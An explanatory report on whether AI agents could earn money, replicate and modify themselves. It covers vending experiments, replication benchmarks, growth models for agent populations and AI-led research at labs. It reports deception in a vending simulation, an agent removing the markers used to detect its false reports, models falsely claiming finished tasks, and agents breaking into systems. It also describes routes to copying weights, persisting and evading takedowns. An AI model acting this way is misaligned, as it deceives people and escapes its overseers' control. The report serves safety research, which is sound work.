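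Costs can fall quickly. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a widely used web programming framework, found that Fable 5.1 completed the project's coding tasks at about half the cost of Fable 5. A similar saving on freelance work would cut the $150 cost in the table to about $75, below the expected revenue.

Newer models may also succeed more often, although results vary widely by type of work. Gemini 4 Carbon passes 45.9% of the long professional tasks in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, while the best model in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of professional tax work, passes 10.8% of attempts. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, note that tests such as the Remote Labor Index use well-defined, fairly self-contained tasks, so a high score would not mean AI could do a whole job. The index also excludes work that involves dealing with clients, which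 a self-funding agent could hardly avoid.

### Can AI systems run a business?

In 2025, Anthropic and the startup Andon Labs had a version of Claude, which they called Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, were to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers and to avoid a negative balance. Claudius lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost.

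The second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), went better. It had newer models, better tools and new locations in New York and London. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Adding an AI "CEO" helped less, since it approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. The shop was still easy to exploit. Claudius and the CEO were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until an employee told them that American law bans such contracts.

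Anthropic withheld a payment interface from Claudius so that a person would approve each purchase. People also delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and resolved problems with customers. The break-even condition leaves out this human help, so a shop could make a profit on its snacks and still be unable to pay for everything it needs to stay open.

Other ventures offer little evidence of large profits. By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines with total sales of more than $14,000 before costs, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* reports that Google's Gemini lost $6,000 running a café in Stockholm before a GPT model replaced it.

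Andon Labs also tests models in a simulation, where every model faces the same task and mistakes lose no real money. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year and deals with late deliveries, dishonest suppliers and customers who want refunds. Each run starts with $500, and the agent's score is its final balance averaged over five runs.

On Vending-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000, as Futurism reported. Claude Opus 5 raised the record to about $11,182 in July 2026, according to TechFeed, which means it gained about $205 a week. Progress between the two was uneven. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Opus 4.8 as better aligned but worse at the task. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000, more than five times the record.

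Those scores come from agents working alone. In a version with three competing agents at the same location, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Competition reduced Opus 5's final balance by more than a third.

Income from deception may be less secure in practice than it looks in a simulation. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented competing quotes to bargain with suppliers and broke 11 truces with other agents. Across six competitive runs, Opus 5 paid only $8.54 in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. Outside a simulation, suppliers can stop selling to a customer who lies to them, and payment companies can close the account of a seller who ignores refunds.

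### Identity checks and payment systems

An AI agent gains little from earning money if it cannot receive or spend it. Banks and many online services want to know which person is behind an account, and an AI system has no legal identity.

Qu and colleagues reply that a cryptocurrency wallet needs only a key. Some services already accept cryptocurrency for access to language models, and others accept it for cloud computing. The paper also cites x402 and Google's payment system AP2 as early examples of how a machine might start and complete a payment without a person.

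An AI agent that does all its business in cryptocurrency may avoid banks, but it loses every client and supplier who won't use it. Payment systems for agents may make the most difference to agents that spend other people's money. If a payment comes out of a person's account, that person can close the account, even if they had little to do with the purchase.

An agent might instead find a person willing to let it use an account in their name. That person could keep the earnings or close the account, and would have leverage over the agent for as long as it needed them.

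### Thin margins and the price of compute

Competition may be a greater obstacle than identity, because an agent has to sell work that other people can get from the same models. For example, a client who needs a short translation can ask a chatbot instead of hiring someone.

SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, who followed 2.26 million contracts on the freelance platform Upwork from 2021 to early 2026. In the kinds of work most exposed to language models, demand fell by about 7% after ChatGPT appeared. A freelancer's education, work history and ratings became worse predictors of who got hired, while the hourly rate became a better one. An AI agent without a reputation could therefore find it easier to get hired, but it would have to compete more on price.

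According to 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, Upwork's contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year, while average income per contract fell by 13%. AI especially hurt contracts of $500 or less, and the median project in the Remote Labor Index is well within that range. However, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found larger budgets for AI-related projects.

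Qu and colleagues accept that an agent's operating costs may exceed its revenue for now. But they argue that it needs to be profitable only in a narrow field, or only some of the time, and that falling costs will make more kinds of work profitable. The point about narrow fields is good, because an agent can ignore the thousands of jobs it does badly. Falling costs help less than they seem to, because they also help everyone else who uses the same models. If competition pushes prices down as fast as costs, the agent's margin won't grow.

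A self-funding agent has no owners or employees to pay, so it could survive at prices that would make a firm go out of business. But an agent with no surplus cannot pay for copies or much else, so this advantage helps it survive more than it helps it grow.

Compute may also become more expensive. If many agents can turn an hour of processor time into income, they will bid for it against one another and against AI companies that need the same processors for research. In the illustrative example, a 19% rise in total costs ends all growth. More efficient models could offset the increase, as the halved bill for Fable 5.1 suggests, because the cost of a finished job matters to the agent, not the hourly price of computing. For that to happen, efficiency would have to keep pace with rising rents.

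### Freezing the money

Qu and colleagues argue that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet through its underlying protocol, but they also suggest that the law could attach obligations to an agent's assets, with powers to freeze or seize its funds. These claims are compatible because even if authorities cannot change the wallet itself, they can act on the businesses an agent needs in order to hold or spend its money. For example, they can order an exchange to freeze the coins it holds for an agent, or tell a cloud company to stop accepting the agent's payments.

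A self-funding agent can also lose access to the model it runs on. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that US export controls interrupted testing of Fable 5 on the Remote Labor Index after evaluators had covered 218 of 240 projects. An agent renting the same model would have lost access too, however much money it had. An agent with its own copy of a model's weights avoids that risk, but it still has to rent machines that can run them.

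Qu and colleagues argue that central control will affect how common such agents are but will not prevent them from existing. An agent can spread its work across several providers and countries, and some developers may release one as an experiment or for malicious purposes. They add that even a few could matter, as early malware and botnets did. That is a reasonable warning about crime and nuisance, but a wide influence gap would require far more resources. With a surplus of $32 a week each, more than 1,500 agents would need a week to save the $50,000 that a company could give a single purchasing agent in an afternoon.

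## Replication: how many copies can run and when their number grows

A company with one useful AI agent can have a thousand by renting more processors and starting the same program on each. The company decides how many run and can stop them all by ending the rental, so it holds most of the influence they add.

An agent can also start instances itself. Developers now train some models to hand parts of a job to subagents, and an agent with a budget could rent servers to run more copies without asking anyone. As long as those copies run on the company's accounts, they show up on its bills and it can still shut them down.

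A self-sustaining population has no sponsor who can do this. Its members obtain machines, money or logins for new members at least as fast as old ones are shut down, lose their accounts or run out of money. Some members might cover their own costs, and others might take resources without permission.

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, count a new member only when it is running and can help add others. A copy of the weights on a disk does not count, and an agent and its subagents count as one member if they act as one system. *Replication* here likewise means starting further working instances that can themselves start more. A company's thousand agents are copies, but they are not replicating if none of them can start another.

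### What copying gives that human groups lack

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) points out that a copy of an AI system can have the original's memory as well as its code, so it starts with everything the original learned on the job. An operator could train one instance as a specialist, start many copies when demand is high, and halt them later without losing what they know. A hospital that needs another surgeon, by contrast, has to hire one or wait years while one trains.

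Copies can also share what they learn after they are made. People have to put their experience into words to share it, and much gets lost. AI instances with the same design can pool full records of what they saw and did, or average the adjustments that learning makes to their weights. Genewein and colleagues add that a record of someone else's actions is sometimes not enough to learn from, because it may not show which action caused which result.

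Copying a system does not copy the processors it runs on. If an operator divides the same hardware among twice as many instances, each gets half as much.

Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 101 agents vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all go wrong on the same questions, the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as a single agent. A developer can vary the agents' instructions, tools or underlying models to make their errors less alike, but then they are no longer exact copies.

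### The argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued in the 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems could overpower humanity without being smarter than people. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so Karnofsky reasoned that whoever trained the first human-level system would already have enough computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year.

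Suppose training takes 10^30 operations and one copy needs 10^14 operations a second. The same amount of computing would run one copy for 10^16 seconds (about 317 million years), or 317 million copies for one year. Karnofsky thought that a population of this size with human-like skills could coordinate, gather money and human allies, and set up computers that people could not easily reach, and that it would threaten civilization if it wanted to disempower humanity.

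The result depends heavily on how much computing each copy needs. If a system needed a hundred times as much to reach human level, about 3 million copies could run. The argument also requires that somebody start the copies and that they share an aim that conflicts with people's.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how large a research workforce one developer could run today if it had expert-level systems. They measure work in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model produces one at a time. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. In one set of AI research tests, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as a researcher's working day. This gives

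10^13 / 500,000 = 20 million researchers.

Allowing for a tenfold error in the second figure either way, they arrive at a range of 2 million to 200 million.

The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as current ones. The 500,000-token figure measures how much the models wrote, which may have little to do with how much a good researcher achieves in a day. The estimate also assigns all of OpenAI's capacity to research, leaving none for its customers. If only a tenth of that capacity went to research and a day's work took ten times as many tokens, there would still be 200,000 AI researchers, compared with the thousands of human researchers that leading AI companies employ.

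It is much less clear how much such a workforce would get done. Chan and colleagues note that additional researchers may duplicate one another's work, that some problems must be solved in sequence, and that any number of mediocre researchers might fail to replace one genius. Their figure therefore measures the supply of labor. Whether that labor would speed up AI research depends on how quickly advances become harder to find.

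The number of AI instances that developers can run could grow quickly. According to Genewein and colleagues, hardware improves by a factor of about 1.5 a year, investment in it grows by a factor of 2.5, and software becomes 3 times as efficient. Multiplied together, these factors come to about 11, which they round down to 10. Ten years at that rate would allow developers to run 10 billion instances for every one they can run today. But developers might use much of the increase for larger models or research instead, and investment cannot grow 2.5-fold a year indefinitely.

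All these estimates concern computers that a developer owns or rents. A system that had lost its developer's support could use almost none of them, so the number of copies it could run would depend on how fast it could get other computers and how long it could keep them.

### A threshold for growth

Crawley and Tanaka model this with a simple comparison of additions and losses. Take a population of N agents that work independently. In each round, every agent tries to add new members and succeeds with probability q. A success adds κ (kappa) members on average, and the population loses a fraction μ (mu) of its existing members. The expected change per round is then

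N(κq − μ).

The population grows if the success rate q is above μ/κ and shrinks if q is below it. If a success adds 0.5 members and 10% of members disappear each round, the break-even success rate is 0.1/0.5, or 20%. The population then shrinks by 2.5% a round at a success rate of 15% and grows by 2.5% a round at 25%. These percentages don't depend on the population's size, N, because additions and losses both rise in proportion to N.

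Cooperation changes this. Suppose all N agents work on one shared attempt, which succeeds with probability p(N). If it succeeds, the population gains κ new members for each existing one, because every member can use what the group has found. The expected change is now

N(κp(N) − μ),

and size matters if larger groups succeed more often.

To estimate how much more often, Crawley and Tanaka treat the task as a search through branching possibilities. If each step offers three options, looking one step further ahead takes about three times as much work. They assume that each extra step also solves a fixed share of the cases that would otherwise fail. Every tripling of work then cuts the failure rate by the same proportion. If N agents do N times the work of one, the success rate is

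p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₁)N^(−s),

where p₁ is the success rate of a single agent and s is the gain from cooperation. With s = 0.05, doubling the number of agents removes only about 3.4% of the remaining failures.

The *population threshold* is the size at which p(N) equals the break-even rate, μ/κ. Solving for N gives

N = [(1 − p₁)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/s).

Suppose a single agent succeeds 5% of the time, and additions and losses are as before. The threshold is then (0.95/0.80)^20, or about 31 agents, when s is 0.05, and (0.95/0.80)^10, or about 6, when s is 0.1.

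| Agents (s = 0.05) | Chance that the joint attempt succeeds | Average change per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | −7.5% |
| 10 | 15% | −2.3% |
| 31 | 20% | 0 |
| 100 | 25% | +2.3% |
| 1,000 | 33% | +6.4% |

Some animal populations die out below a certain size and grow above it, even though the individual animals are the same. Ecologists call this pattern a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

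Safety tests can miss the threshold if they use too few agents. In one of Crawley and Tanaka's examples, a laboratory tests groups of up to 16 agents and finds that they would die out, but the same agents would multiply in a group of more than about 463. Crawley and Tanaka propose that developers increase the number of agents gradually, measure how success changes, and estimate the threshold again for each new model.

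The formula uses averages, which make growth look easier than it would usually be. A joint attempt succeeds or fails for the whole group. At the threshold, a group of 31 typically succeeds in one round out of five. It grows by 40% after losses in that round and shrinks by 10% in each of the other four. Since 1.4 × 0.9^4 is about 0.92, the group ends up 8% smaller. The average size stays constant only because a few lucky groups grow a great deal. A typical group would need a success rate of about 24% to maintain its size, which takes about 83 agents.

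### How well can a single system replicate?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *RepliBench*, a set of 20 tests of replication skills, in 2025. *RepliBench* divides replication into four components and tests them separately, using simulated versions of outside services where possible.

| Component | The task | Results in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Get a copy of a model's weights out of a protected system | Poor against more realistic defenses |
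| Obtaining resources | Acquire money or computing power | Good at renting servers and handling cryptocurrency, some success in persuading simulated people to give money, complete failure at identity checks |
| Replicating onto compute | Set up working copies that can do the same | Weak |
| Persistence | Keep access to the machines and avoid coming back under human control | Weak |

On 15 of the 20 tests, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This standard is generous, because a model that succeeds on only 7% of independent attempts would meet it. The best model met the same standard on the hardest versions of 9 tests. The scores measure ability imperfectly, because some models claimed to have finished tasks they had not started, and others refused after identifying the test environment as a simulation.

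AISI's newest published results are in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The institute repeated 11 of the 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 had succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models still did best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to set up copies and keep them running.

A system can do well on separate tests and still be unlikely to complete the whole job. If it had to pass four independent stages, with a 60% chance at each, it would succeed only 13% of the time. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that even a perfect score on the tests would not prove that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try to without being told.

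More recent experiments have combined the stages. In the Palisade Research study *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents could set up working copies of a model on deliberately vulnerable test machines. Within one family of models, the success rate rose from 6% to 81% in less than a year.

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) examined whether a small model could spread across cheap internet-connected devices, such as television boxes and smart ovens. In their simplified tests at Anthropic, some larger models could complete the whole process. Small models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to catch up by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. They thought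 such a population might take days to double, but would be hard to shut down because it had no central point.

The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports critics' objections that the experiments were simplified, ran the controlling model elsewhere and did not show self-replication. The objection about the controlling model is serious under Crawley and Tanaka's way of counting, because a device that depends on a model running elsewhere cannot start another device by itself and so does not count as a new member of the population. Shutting down the controlling model would stop the whole process.

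None of these experiments provides a value for p₁ that is usable in the formula. Success rates depend on how well the machines are defended, and in a real attempt the AI system would also have to find suitable machines and keep control of them.

### Whether copies add up

The gain from cooperation, s, strongly affects the threshold, but the evidence about it comes from tasks other than replication. The most impressive example of a large team comes from mathematics, where OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and obtained a proof that solutions can break down in finite time when an external force acts on the fluid.

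We cannot tell from that success how much the last few thousand agents contributed. OpenAI also reported that the share of a set of open mathematical problems its system solved rose roughly with the logarithm of computing power, so going from 1,000 units of computing power to 10,000 would raise the share about as much as going from 10 to 100. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI did not specify whether the extra computing power went to more agents or to longer work by each one. They cite another experiment in which success at reproducing software rose logarithmically with the number of agents, up to 1,024.

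The published cybersecurity results cover at most 16 agents. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to OpenAI's scores for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents on two tests, at five settings for how long the model reasons. One can put the resulting values of s into the example above, where a single agent succeeds 5% of the time and a 20% success rate is enough to break even.

| Test | Estimated s, lowest to highest | Threshold in the example |
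|---|---|---|
| SEC-Bench Pro (producing attacks on known software flaws) | 0.025 to 0.069 | 967 down to 12 |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 0.113 to 0.328 | 5 down to 2 |

Each estimate of s rests on three data points, and neither test involves adding members to a population, so the thresholds are not forecasts. But their range, from 2 to 967, shows that nobody can infer much about the threshold without measuring cooperation on the relevant tasks.

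Larger groups may also do much less useful work per agent. Sixteen agents produced only about 4.5 times as much text as one on SEC-Bench Pro and about 7.4 times as much on BrowseComp, though text is a rough measure of work. If work grew with the number of agents as text did on BrowseComp, the threshold in Crawley and Tanaka's example would rise from 463 agents to 1,714.

Coordination could even make a group perform worse as it grows. In another version of the model, messages and disagreements eventually outweigh what new members contribute. The population then grows only if it has between about 760 and 2,610 members. Crawley and Tanaka point out that this upper limit disappears if a large group can split into independent teams or leave some agents idle.

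Teams might also be careless. In human groups, each member may leave a problem to the others, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. If agents did the same, one unchecked error could make a long project fail, and a thousand copies would achieve much less than a thousand times the work of one. A large team could avoid this by making one member responsible for checking the rest.

Agents may also cooperate when nobody wants them to. According to Chan and colleagues, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a security test in 2026 coordinated and broke into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face.

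### Takedowns and scarce machines

Cooperation improves success so slowly that faster takedowns can greatly raise the threshold. The thresholds below use the earlier figures for additions and single-agent success.

| Members lost per round | Break-even success rate | Threshold at s = 0.05 | Threshold at s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 31 | 6 |
| 15% | 30% | about 450 | 21 |
| 20% | 40% | about 9,800 | 99 |
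| 30% | 60% | about 33 million | about 5,700 |
| 50% | 100% | none | none |

If defenders remove 20% of members each round instead of 10%, the threshold rises about 300-fold at the lower value of s. More capable agents lower the threshold. When defenders remove 10% each round, raising a single agent's success rate from 5% to 10% lowers it from 31 to about 11.

Crawley and Tanaka assume that a population loses the same share of its members at every size. A large population might be easier to notice, because it uses more electricity, sends more traffic and gives more people a reason to investigate. Suppose losses start at 10% a round and rise by one percentage point for every 100 members. With s at 0.05, the population then grows only when it has between about 38 and 530 members. If losses rise by three percentage points per 100 members, the population shrinks at every size.

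Defenders could also become overwhelmed. A population of agents that doubles every five days grows by about 15% a day. If security teams can remove 500 agents a day, they can shrink the population while it is below about 3,400, but above that threshold it grows faster than they can remove agents. The threshold exists even if the agents don't cooperate, and it makes early action more effective. Automated defenses could raise the threshold, particularly if a cloud provider can close thousands of accounts at once.

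A shortage of machines limits a population differently. Suppose only 10,000 suitable machines exist, and the number of new members per success falls in proportion to the share of machines already taken. The population still starts growing at just over 31 members, because almost every machine is free then. But it levels off at about 4,700, where new machines are found only fast enough to replace losses.

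The hardware a copy needs depends on the model. Small models can run on many cheap devices, but they are less capable, and the devices are slow. The largest models need expensive processors, which are mostly in data centers whose owners pay for the electricity and so have reason to notice unexplained use. A large population of small models could therefore be hard to remove but have much less influence than a smaller number of strong models running with a company's money and permission.

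Exact copying can also help defenders. If every copy behaves the same way, a sign that reveals one may reveal them all, and fixing one software flaw may close the route they all use. Agents that vary their methods would be harder to recognize, but they would have to find and test those variations, and a discovery by one would be less likely to work for the rest.

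## Self-modification: what AI systems already change about themselves and their successors

Copies of an AI system start out with the same weaknesses as the original, so a system has to change to get better at its work. *Self-modification* is when a system changes its own memory, tools, code or weights, or designs a successor. The forms of self-modification differ in how much of the system they alter and how easily people can undo them.

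### From notes to weights

The shallowest form of self-modification is note-taking. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can write down what it learns about a project, such as a mistake the user has corrected, and read the notes the next time it starts. The notes change the agent's behavior but not its weights, and deleting the notes file reverses the change.

An agent can also rewrite the software around its model. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that does this. Its name comes from the Gödel machine, an older theoretical design that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are rarely feasible, so the Darwin version tries changes out and keeps an archive of the resulting agents. In each round, an agent from the archive reviews records of its failures, chooses a change and edits its own code. The new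 version takes a coding test and joins the archive if it still works. After 80 rounds, with the underlying model unchanged, the best agent solved 50% of a set of real software problems, up from 20%. It had acquired better tools for viewing and editing files, and it produced several solutions and chose among them.

A higher score did not always mean a better agent. In an experiment meant to stop agents from falsely reporting that they had used a tool, one version raised its score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect false reports.

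People had fixed in advance how this process chose which agent to develop further and how it came up with changes. Later systems loosen both constraints, though people still choose the tests. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025), found that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be, so their system judges agents by their descendants. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts the procedure for inventing changes into the code the agent can edit.

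A model can also write its own training material. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a small model read a passage and write out its implications. They trained the model on what it had written, then asked it questions about the passage without showing it the text again. It answered 47% of the questions correctly, compared with 33.5% when they trained it on the passage alone. But as the model learned new passages, it forgot some of what it had learned from earlier ones.

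Training a model on text it wrote already changes its weights, and a newer method does this in the middle of a task. The method builds on AlphaEvolve, a system Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. In AlphaEvolve, language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become starting points for more changes. This process does not change the models' weights. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar search that also trains the model on its own attempts at that one problem before it makes more. Such a change is harder to undo than a note because it is spread across a huge number of weights that nobody can read one by one, so the operator would usually restore a saved copy of the model.

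AlphaEvolve also provides an early example of the deepest form, the design of a successor. It found a way to make one calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened the training by 1%. Gemini models proposed the changes, so they helped shorten their successors' training. The effect was small, since at 1% per generation it would take 69 generations to halve the training time.

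### When a model writes the next model's code

The definition of self-modification is harder to apply when a model writes most of the code for the next model but people choose the goals. The old model's weights do not change, and the company may retire it when the new one is ready. This counts as self-modification, if at all, because the model helps to design its successor. How much it designs depends on what people leave it to decide.

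Dahl's comparison of probabilities suggests judging a model's influence on its successor by how different the successor would be if another competent programmer had written the code. If people specified every function, the successor would hardly differ, because the model only carried out their design. If they asked for a faster training run and accepted whatever passed the checks, the model chose the method, and another programmer might have chosen a different one. The company chose the goal in both cases, so a model can influence how its successor is built without having any say in what the successor is for.

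The company gains most from this arrangement, because it gets a better product sooner and decides how many copies of the new model to run and what they may do. The old model gets no money, computing power or access. It would gain influence of its own only if its choices shaped the successor in ways that people had not asked for and did not notice. This is easier when nobody reads the code closely, because people who approve code unread leave the decisions in it to the model.

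Whether this arrangement counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. In the broad sense, each improved AI system helps to produce a better one, which is already happening. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, which the company has not built. According to the technology news site Tom's Hardware, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the piece a "bait and switch" because it presented faster coding under human direction, not a system improving itself. He is right that the evidence falls short of the strict definition, but Anthropic says this too. It is more useful to ask how much of the work AI now does, and which parts.

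### Code, output and leadership

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase. Before Claude Code appeared in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The 80% figure is probably conservative, because Anthropic's attribution method misses some of Claude's work and the remaining code includes some that other programs generated automatically.

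The typical Anthropic engineer also merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on the company's research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's newest model, as without any AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

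Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes were useful, but they did not save the company four years of work, because no one would have spent that long on them.

Even a real fourfold gain per researcher would not make AI progress four times as fast, because research also needs computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes an estimate by Anthropic that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the gain it observed, or about 40-fold. Redwood, an AI safety organization, guesses that making researchers work 5 times as fast would be enough. One can compare the two by assuming that the pace rises as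 a fixed power of researchers' speed:

pace = speed^a.

Anthropic's estimate implies that a = ln 2 / ln 40, or about 0.19, and Redwood's implies that a = ln 2 / ln 5, or about 0.43. A fourfold gain would then make progress 1.3 times as fast under Anthropic's estimate and 1.8 times as fast under Redwood's.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Soni's Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) gives 1% for March. The estimate uses a scale from the research organization Epoch AI, with levels for work in which AI collaborates with people, leads, or acts with full autonomy. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work and was fully autonomous in none of it.

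Claude models did the rating, which is an obvious weakness. Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean summary of the post, notes that outsiders could verify the index only with a common method and a check on the judge by a third party or another company's model.

### Three tests of research ability

Anthropic has also tested Claude on separate parts of research, starting with a task that has a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

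Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and that real training runs would speed up less, presumably because its engineers have already removed most of the easily fixed inefficiencies. The comparison between models is more reliable because they all started from the same code.

The second test left more to the agents. They received an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The floor was the weak supervisor's own score, and the ceiling was the strong model's score after training on correct answers. With an invented floor of 60 and ceiling of 80, closing 23% of the gap would raise the score to 64.6, and closing 97% would raise it to 79.4.

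Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents closed 97% in a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. If the two researchers each worked 40 hours, the agents had ten times as long, so the test does not show that agents accomplish more per hour than people. But each hour of an agent's work cost about $22.50, and a company can run many agents at once.

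The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which matters if the aim is to build a better successor. A method can do well on a small model by exploiting a quirk of the setup, and agents that try hundreds of ideas against the same score are likely to find such methods. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Many research problems have no score that agents can use to check their progress.

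The third test examined judgment. Anthropic picked 129 moments from its researchers' sessions with Claude on open-ended problems in early 2026, each one a point where the researcher had taken a detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the researcher did. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

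These were moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so a model could win without having better judgment overall. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models won only about 20% of the time. If that figure holds for Mythos Preview, it would beat the researcher on average only in work where more than two-thirds of the researcher's choices were poor. Chance alone could also shift each result from the 129 moments by about 8 percentage points either way. The rise from 51% to 64% is some evidence that models are getting better at choosing a next step, but not that they choose better than the researchers.

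### OpenAI's research intern

In 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. It announced on September 6 in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had succeeded. By "intern", the company means a system that people direct and that can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would keep a skilled researcher busy for a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

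Much of its evidence concerns how heavily its researchers use agents. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of model output a day at customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. The research organization ran 3.1 hours of agent work for each hour of human work. Until June, agents had worked fewer hours than humans.

These figures measure what OpenAI put in, and they would rise even if the agents wasted most of their time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the 3.1 figure measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI also found that experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but its computing power had grown too, which alone would allow more experiments.

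The success rates, which are more informative, generally rose between January and July on tasks whose outcome OpenAI could determine. Over the same period, a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. An intern who needs that much help can still save a researcher most of a day, but can't be relied on to solve a problem overnight without supervision.

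People also control the computing power, so OpenAI could stop particular lines of work quickly. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a training service and paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks. In August it placed extra restrictions on one model, Astra. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class training fell by 59% in the workloads it analyzed, but increased use for research on other models offset about 85% of the drop.

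### Whose measurements

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI chose and defined the goal, took the measurements and graded the result. The same is true of most of Anthropic's figures. Both companies benefit if investors and customers think their models are unusually useful, but they also have some reason to play down progress that might bring regulation. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, public evidence on the subject depends almost wholly on patchy information that companies release voluntarily.

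Employees' own estimates are especially hard to rely on. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's previous research had found that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic accepts that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them, but replies that the poll, the volume of code and the test results all support the same conclusion. This reply is reasonable but limited, because the measures share some biases. For example, Claude judged several of the tests.

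The companies also respond by publishing their methods and giving outsiders access. Between August and October 2026, METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR received no payment for this work. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), other ways of analyzing the data gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4 times.

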